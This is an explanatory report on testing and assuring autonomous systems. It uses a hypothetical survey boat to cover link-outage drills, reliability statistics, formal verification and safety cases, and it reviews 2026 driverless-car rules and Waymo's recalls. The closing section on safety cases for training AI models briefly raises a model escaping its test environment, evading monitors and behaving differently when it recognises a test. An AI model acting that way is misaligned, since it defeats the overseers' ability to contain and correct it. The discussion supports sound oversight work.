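Bulusu notes that a sensor's slow drift may go unnoticed until the controller reaches its limits or starts to oscillate. Systems can therefore pass laboratory tests but still fail in the field, where drift, wear and timing errors combine.

Speeding up a gradual fault to save time can spoil the test. If testers sped up the boat's compass drift from one degree a minute to one degree a second, for example, the limit on heading changes could catch the faster drift, although it would miss the real one. They should keep the true rate, or start the simulation with a compass that is already 15 degrees out. They also need to start some tests with a worn engine, a weak battery and weed on the hull, because the boat's condition will have changed by day eight of a voyage.

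### Link-outage drills

In a link-outage drill, testers cut the link at a moment the shore operator doesn't expect and then leave the boat alone. An observer on an escort vessel has a separate emergency stop. If the observer uses it, the drill counts as a failure, even if the boat might have recovered.

The drills should cover every phase in the lost-link procedure, and several kinds of silence:

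- An outage of 119 seconds and another of 121, to check both sides of the 120-second timer.
- A link that works in only one direction, so that the boat hears the shore but nobody hears the boat.
- Heartbeats that arrive three minutes late.
- A perfect link with nobody at the desk.

Many faults appear only when the link comes back. Testers might cut it again 50 seconds into the boat's 60-second wait, deliver a stop order that has expired, replay an old command, or have two shore centres claim control at the same time. They should also ask the operator for the boat's position, mode and faults before the boat hands over control. If the operator can't answer, the handover has failed, even if the software worked correctly.

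Some drills can use an emulator, which imitates a poor link on a workbench. For *AQUILA* (2025), experimenters flew a drone in spirals up to 500 metres over urban and suburban areas to measure its mobile connection. They measured no packet loss at any altitude, then set their emulator to a steady 3 megabits per second with a round trip of 120 milliseconds. These settings are reasonable for testing a slow link, but a survey boat tested with them would never lose contact. Its testers should replay a log of real outages, including the long ones that cluster in storms.

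### How many successes are enough

If failures happen at a constant rate of *λ* an hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure per 100 hours. Testers need 30 million failure-free hours to show that the rate is at most one per ten million hours. That is 150,000 survey voyages, or about 86 years of continuous running for a fleet of 40 boats.

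For lost links it is more useful to count events. If the boat mishandles a fraction *p* of them, it gets through *n* independent drills without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 1%, the testers need:

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.07, which rounds up to 299

At 40 minutes each, 299 drills take about 200 hours, which is practical. But a 1% failure rate is a fairly lenient target. With the 120-second timer, the boat declares about five losses per voyage, so it could still mishandle at least one on about one voyage in 20.

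The boat is also likely to pass only if it is much more reliable than claimed. A boat that fails in 0.5% of events has only a 22% chance of completing 299 drills without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 drills, and the testers must choose it before they start, because extending a test after a bad result makes it too easy to pass. If they repair the software after a failure, the count normally starts again, because the earlier drills tested a different program.

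The assumption that the drills are independent is the one most likely to be wrong. If the testers run all 299 drills in one calm week in the same bay, they may have tested only a handful of situations many times each.

### Butler and Finelli on very low failure rates

Aircraft software faces much stricter targets. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours on average. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

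One possible way around this is to fix bugs during testing and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. As testers removed six bugs from one program, its probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, estimates of the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

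They also considered a slower system that receives one input a minute, with tests running 1,000 times faster than real time. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, finding the last bug would still take 19 to 66 years.

Such software may already meet the target, but no feasible test can show that it does. Butler and Finelli conclude that designers must either accept a reliability requirement low enough to test or give up on establishing reliability by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

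Less extreme targets are feasible to test. The survey boat's owners need 30,000 hours without a failure to show that it fails at most once in 10,000 hours, and 40 boats could complete those hours in about a month.

### Kalra and Paddock on driving distance

Kalra and Paddock did the same kind of calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

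Since some deaths are likely, they also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show a real improvement over human drivers. If the cars were 20% safer, it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common and so easier to measure, and 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

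*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash numbers. That criticism doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which we get from the exact formula that also gives the 299 drills. The RAND figure it cites, 5 billion miles, assumes about 43 deaths, and the Gaussian approximation is reasonable at that number.

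Fleets have grown far beyond 100 cars since then. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports Waymo's own figures up to March 2026. They imply about three crashes with serious injuries or worse, where human drivers would have had about 48. Waymo was adding more than 4 million miles a week, so at that pace it would have passed 275 million miles in July.

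This is strong evidence about serious crashes on those roads, though Waymo did the analysis itself. It doesn't overturn Kalra and Paddock's argument, which was about proving safety before release. Waymo collected these miles while its cars were already driving among the public, and a developer that keeps updating its software can't count every mile as a test of the latest version.

Data from a single city can be too small a sample to assess rare, severe crashes. Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a statistically significant difference. But over that distance, an average human driver would be expected to have only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and would have a 30% chance of having none.

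### Getting by with fewer trials

Bayesian methods combine the trial results with the testers' prior beliefs, expressed as a probability for each possible failure rate. If the survey boat's testers start by treating every rate as equally likely, they need 298 clean drills to be 95% sure that the boat mishandles fewer than 1% of lost links, one fewer than they would need without a Bayesian method. If they also count 200 clean simulator drills in full, they need only 98 at sea, but this assumes that a simulated drill is as informative as a real one. If they count each simulated drill as a tenth of a real one, they need 278 at sea.

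A claim of a very low failure rate depends almost entirely on the testers' confidence before the test. For example, a 30,000-hour test supplies only a thousandth of the evidence needed to claim one failure in ten million hours.

Accelerated scenario testing simulates rare events without the uneventful hours between them. Suppose an autonomous boat meets a ship head-on in a storm, with its link down, once every 1,000 hours on average. If 299 trials without a failure show that the boat fails in at most 1% of these encounters, then they cause at most one accident per 100,000 hours. The boat would need about 300,000 hours at sea to have 299 such encounters, while simulating them at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours.

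That saving depends on knowing how often the encounter happens. If it happens once in 100 hours, the accident rate could be ten times as high. The trials also have to vary as real encounters do, and the testers need a similar estimate for every other dangerous scenario, including the ones they haven't imagined. Butler and Finelli add that somebody or something has to judge whether each response was correct, which can take longer than running the test.

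### Formal verification of a mode-switching rule

Formal verification uses mathematics to check that a property holds in every situation a model allows. In model checking, a computer searches all the states the model can reach. In theorem proving, an engineer derives the property from the model's rules, usually with software that checks each step.

Suppose the survey boat has a simple rule: "If the link is lost, order the boat to hold position, unless it is in the shipping lane." The designers want to prove that the boat never holds position in the lane. Their model has four variables with two values each:

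- the boat is in open water or in the lane
- it is travelling or holding
- the link is working or lost
- an order to hold is waiting to take effect, or none is

That gives 16 combinations. Each step lasts one second, and an order takes effect on the next step. A model checker would soon find this sequence:

1. The boat is travelling in open water, a metre from the lane, when it declares the link lost. The computer orders a hold.
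2. The boat crosses into the lane before the order takes effect.
3. The boat holds position among the ships.

Sea trials would almost never catch this mistake. The dangerous moment lasts one second in each crossing, and with the 120-second timer the boat declares a loss about 0.025 times an hour, so the mistake would show up in about one crossing in 145,000.

The designers can fix it by adding a buffer zone that extends 2 km from each side of the lane. The computer then orders a hold only when the boat is in open water beyond the buffer. The boat can't travel 2 km in one step, so when the hold takes effect it is either in open water or just inside the buffer. A holding boat stays in its zone, so it never holds in the lane, however long the voyage and however often the link fails. The new model has 24 combinations, few enough to check by hand.

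A rule that never ordered a hold would also pass, so the designers must also prove that a boat that stays out of contact eventually reaches open water and holds there. Farrell and colleagues call the first kind of property safety (something bad never happens) and the second liveness (something good eventually happens).

Both proofs assume that the boat knows its position to within 2 km, that its engine works, and that no current is strong enough to move it while it holds. A spoofed satellite signal could make the first assumption false even if the boat follows the rule. The boat's program also has to match the rule the designers checked. Farrell and colleagues recommend linking such models to the actual software and to monitors that run alongside it. A monitor on the boat could raise an alarm if the boat moved 100 metres while it was supposed to be holding.

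Size is another limit, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to check. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that formal methods are practical only for systems designed to suit them. For the survey boat, this means keeping the mode-switching rule small and separate from the learned controller.

Learned components are harder to verify because their correct behaviour is harder to specify. A designer can define "never hold in the lane" exactly, but nobody can write a formula that identifies every image containing a ship. Farrell and colleagues report progress in analysing neural networks in isolation, but they say that turning those results into guarantees about a whole system is an open problem.

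### Releasing in stages

Some uncertainty will remain when the boats start work, but the owners can limit the harm an undiscovered fault could do by deploying them in stages. Kalra and Paddock likewise suggest pilot studies before widespread use. The table shows a possible plan, with the 3/*n* upper bound on the failure rate for each stage if no serious failure occurs during it. The last column gives the chance that the stage would expose a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 hours.

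| Stage | Boat-hours | Failure rate could still be | Chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boat in sheltered water, with an escort | 2,000 | 1 in 670 hours | 18% |
| Five boats in open water, away from the lane | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 hours | 86% |
| 40 boats on all routes | 400,000 | 1 in 130,000 hours | Almost 100% |

The first stage would probably miss the fault, so its main purpose is to catch frequent problems while an escort is close enough to help. The calculation also assumes that the fault is equally likely to appear everywhere. If it appears only in the lane, the second stage can't expose it, so the owners should add a stage in which a few boats cross the lane with an escort before all 40 cross it.

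## Building and maintaining the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Before the owners let 40 boats cross the shipping lane, somebody has to decide whether the tests and proofs show that the boats are safe enough. The safety case sets out that reasoning so that other people can check it.

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the boat avoids ships without help". Evidence is whatever the designers can show to support the claim, such as logs of simulated encounters. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the simulated ships move like real ones. An assumption is something the designers take as true, such as that the boat has to avoid only one ship a day. A recorded doubt, or defeater, is a specific reason why the claim might be false despite the evidence.

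### Twenty-four hours without a link

Suppose the designers claim that if the survey boat loses its link inside its operating domain, it will stay acceptably safe for the next 24 hours. They define "acceptably safe" as at most one accident per 1,000 such losses, and they count being adrift or having no working computer as an accident. Five smaller claims support the main one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
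|---|---|---|
| The boat notices the loss and follows the procedure | 299 clean link drills, covering every phase of the voyage | All the drills took place in one calm week |
| It avoids ships without help | Simulated encounters, checked against sea trials | Neither the radar nor the camera detects some small craft |
| It never holds position in the lane | A proof of the mode-switching rule, and tests that the program matches it | A false satellite position is more than 2 km out |
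| It stays under control after losing a computer or its engine | Failure rates, changeover tests, and anchor tests in rough water | One flood disables both computers, or the water is too deep to anchor |
| It has enough fuel to wait and then reach shelter | Fuel use measured in 2.5-metre waves | Holding position in those waves burns twice as much as expected |

Together, these claims establish the main claim only if no other hazard matters over 24 hours. The hazard analysis is the evidence that none does, but it may be incomplete because STPA and FMEA each missed hazards that the other found.

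The illustrative failure rates from earlier sections show where the case is weak. Over 24 hours, the chance of losing both computers or of a failed changeover is about 0.00024. The chance that the engine fails permanently and the anchor doesn't hold is about 0.00012. Together these leave 0.00064 of the permitted 0.001 for everything else.

If the boat has to avoid one ship a day, 299 clean simulated encounters are too few. They show only that it fails in at most 1% of encounters, ten times the whole allowance. To lower that limit to 0.05%, the designers need 5,990 clean encounters, which take about six weeks on one simulator at ten minutes each. The remaining 0.014% has to cover the lost-link procedure. The boat could still mishandle 1% of lost links, so the designers must also argue that no more than about one mishandled loss in 70 leads to an accident.

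With the fuel supply considered earlier, the boat can hold position for only 12 of the 24 hours, so the safety case has to cover an unsupervised journey home as well as the wait. If the route home crosses the shipping lane, the operator must have approved the crossing before the link failed.

### Guidance from York and UL 4600

The University of York has published two guides to building such arguments. The first, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE, 2022), covers the whole system in eight stages. Developers describe the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and set out a safe operating concept, a plan for keeping the system safe in those scenarios. They then derive safety requirements, justify the design, look for hazardous failures, plan for operation outside the intended context and verify the result. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template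 of claims that developers fill in for their own system.

An assessor using SACE checks that each stage follows from the one before. For the survey boat, the assessor might pick the 2.5-metre wave limit and ask which scenario it came from, which requirement enforces it, how the boat measures waves, and what it does at 2.6 metres. If the designers can't answer one of these questions, the safety case has a gap, even if the boat has passed every test.

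The second guide, Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS, 2021), applies the same approach to a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. For the classifier that recognises ships, an assessor would check that its required detection rate comes from a hazard to the boat. The assessor would also ask whether the training images include rain, darkness and unlit wooden craft, whether the final tests used images the developers had never seen, and whether the classifier still works on the boat's own camera and computer.

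UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, relies more on lists. Its third edition, published in 2023, lists topics that a safety case must address, along with common mistakes. Some items are mandatory, and developers need a good reason to leave out many of the others. An independent assessor checks that the case covers the topics, that its arguments are coherent and that evidence supports them. A long list can remind designers of something they forgot, such as a recovery crew boarding the boat while its engine is running, but it can also encourage them to complete items without much thought.

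SACE, AMLAS and UL 4600 don't set an acceptable accident rate. Two developers could follow all three and build systems with very different levels of risk, so an owner or regulator still has to choose the limit.

### What the new road rules require

The United Nations forum for vehicle standards approved rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for Global Technical Regulation No. 26, lists four main duties for manufacturers. They must run a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must document a safety case showing that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. After release, they must monitor and report on the system's safety.

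UN Regulation No. 185 takes a similar approach to approving cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the working group behind both texts, explained in March that they rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service. This makes sense for systems that meet too many situations to test, but two authorities could judge the same safety case differently. A guidance document dated 13 November covers evidence and the structure of safety cases, and is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

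California's rules define a safety case as a structured argument that gives a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The wording closely follows an earlier UK Ministry of Defence definition. The January 2026 revision of California DMV's *Express Terms*, issued for comment, lists 14 elements for the manufacturer to describe, including the operating domain, testing, cybersecurity, incident response and remote operations. For remote assistance, the manufacturer must give the average and maximum communication delays and describe how it tested that operations can tolerate them.

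The manufacturer doesn't have to submit all its evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be too technical and voluminous, so the department wants a description of how the evidence supports the safety case. The department also declines to prescribe one safety standard, because no single standard covers everything. A description is easier to review, but it is the company's own account of its evidence, so the reviewer has to know what might be missing to ask for it.

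| Rules | Legal status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted on 24 June 2026, but manufacturers have no duty to follow it until a country writes it into its own law |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Still a draft under the treaty, and will count as adopted after a six-month notice period unless enough countries object |
| California's rules | Approved on 28 April 2026, with some parts taking effect in stages |

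The United Nations (2026) received the draft of Regulation No. 185 from the treaty's administrative committee on 28 July, so the notice period can't end before 28 January 2027. Once the regulation is in force, countries that apply it will recognise one another's approvals, but Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no system for mutual recognition. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

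The Teamsters union has also sued to repeal the part of California's rules that allows tests of driverless heavy trucks, arguing that the department followed a flawed process (Teamsters, 2026).

### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes the system and its surroundings at the time of writing. To keep it valid, its owners need measurements that check particular claims or assumptions while the system is in service. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators. Accident counts alone are a poor choice because accidents are rare, and by the time one happens, an assumption may have been false for months.

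The owners should also decide in advance which readings will make them restrict the boats. Otherwise, they will have to choose a limit when a suspension would already be expensive.

| What the boats record | Assumption it checks | Trigger (illustrative) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships avoided per boat per day | One a day | More than 1.3 over a week | Restrict surveys to quieter water |
| Closest distance to each ship | At least 200 metres | Any pass under 100 metres | Stop work in that area until somebody finds the cause |
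| Fuel used while holding position | One litre an hour | More than 1.5 litres an hour | Increase the return reserve |
| Entry into the lane without permission | Never happens | One entry | Withdraw permission to cross from every boat |

The first trigger comes from the accident budget. At 1.3 ships a day, avoiding ships would use up the allowance left for the lost-link procedure. With all 40 boats at sea, a week gives 280 boat-days of data, which is enough to distinguish 1.3 ships a day from 1.

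Under change control, the designers identify which claims depend on a part of the design before changing it, then repeat the tests behind those claims. Retraining the ship classifier means repeating the simulated encounters but not the anchor tests, and changing the 120-second timer means repeating the link drills. Changes in the surroundings matter too, since a new ferry route could make the assumption of one ship a day false even if the boat itself hasn't changed.

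Permission to resume should depend on new evidence about the claim that failed. A month without incidents provides little such evidence if the boats were in port the whole time.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo repeatedly had to restrict freeway driving because its robotaxis entered closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the first incidents. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

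Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It found that the cars had failed to recognise construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. New software addressed these problems and slowed the cars when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all the affected cars by 29 June.

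The cars returned on the assumption that these changes would keep them out of closed lanes, but the incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that recall documents list eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". The January text of the rules defines this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the department waits for an investigation to finish. The department could therefore act before anyone was hurt, and Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

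Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its US markets. On 19 November, it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. The cars are staying off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy. Before they can return to freeways in California, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It will need better evidence than it had in June, since whatever tests it ran then did not prevent the autumn incidents.

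The spring filing describes 13 incidents on only three days. A closure that misled one car apparently misled others, which is a common-cause failure across the fleet. Incidents per million miles would hide this pattern, so a company should also count how many closures its cars get wrong. The published totals don't show whether the June update helped. There were 13 incidents in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, but nobody outside the company can compare the rates without the freeway mileage for each period.

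Two other recalls raise doubts about whether a remedy worked. In December 2025, Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Most known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, and NHTSA is investigating whether the fix failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

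The other recall concerned flooded roads. By 20 April 2026, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Narrowing the operating domain is often the right response to a failed claim, but the company then has to show that the cars stay within the new limits.

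### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod Review

Leveson, who developed STPA, makes a more basic criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion and to explain away the rest. She argues that safety analysis should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her concern. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a better one could have prevented the accident. The people who prepared the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open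 and another 30% unclassified.

An independent adviser had also approved the work, and the review found that the adviser had failed to do its job properly. So hiring a second organisation to challenge the safety case isn't enough. It also needs access to the evidence, time to examine it and the authority to refuse approval. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the real risks. He suggested calling them "risk cases".

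*Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) addresses bias by asking safety case writers to search actively for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and to record why they accepted or rejected each one. A reviewer can then see which doubts the writers considered and add others. The case is complete when no remaining doubt seems likely to change the decision. Some doubts may stay open if their risk is small enough.

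Suppose the survey boat passes all 5,990 simulated encounters, but a sea trial like the one considered earlier finds that the radar and camera both miss 15 of 1,000 small craft. That 1.5% miss rate is thirty times the failure rate the safety case allows. An author looking for support could cite the simulation and leave the sea trial in a separate report on sensors. If the author instead records the trial in the safety case as a defeater, the designers have to address it, perhaps by improving the sensors or keeping the boat away from fishing grounds.

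Recording doubts seems a good way to counter the bias Leveson describes, though there is little experimental evidence that it makes systems safer. Authors can still fill the list with doubts that are easy to reject. One check is to plant a few errors in a copy of the case and count how many the reviewers find, as testers do with software.

### A safety case for training AI models

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training the most capable AI models. A model that can use tools during training can do harm before its release, so a safety case that covers only the finished product would come too late.

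The survey boat's case describes a fixed design, but a model changes throughout training. Evidence that the model couldn't escape its test environment may no longer hold a week later. The developer would therefore have to repeat the tests during training and decide in advance which results would lead them to stop the run.

Such a case would probably rely on containing the model, monitoring it and being able to stop it, and there is little published evidence that these measures work. OpenAI's July account of its long-running model, for example, left out the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. A developer could stage hundreds of escape attempts and show that the monitor caught them all, but a more capable model might try something the testers had not thought of. It might also behave differently if it recognised the test.

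Developers and regulators have not agreed on how much risk a training run may carry. Without an agreed limit and measured detection rates, a developer could describe its precautions in a safety case but could not show that they were sufficient.
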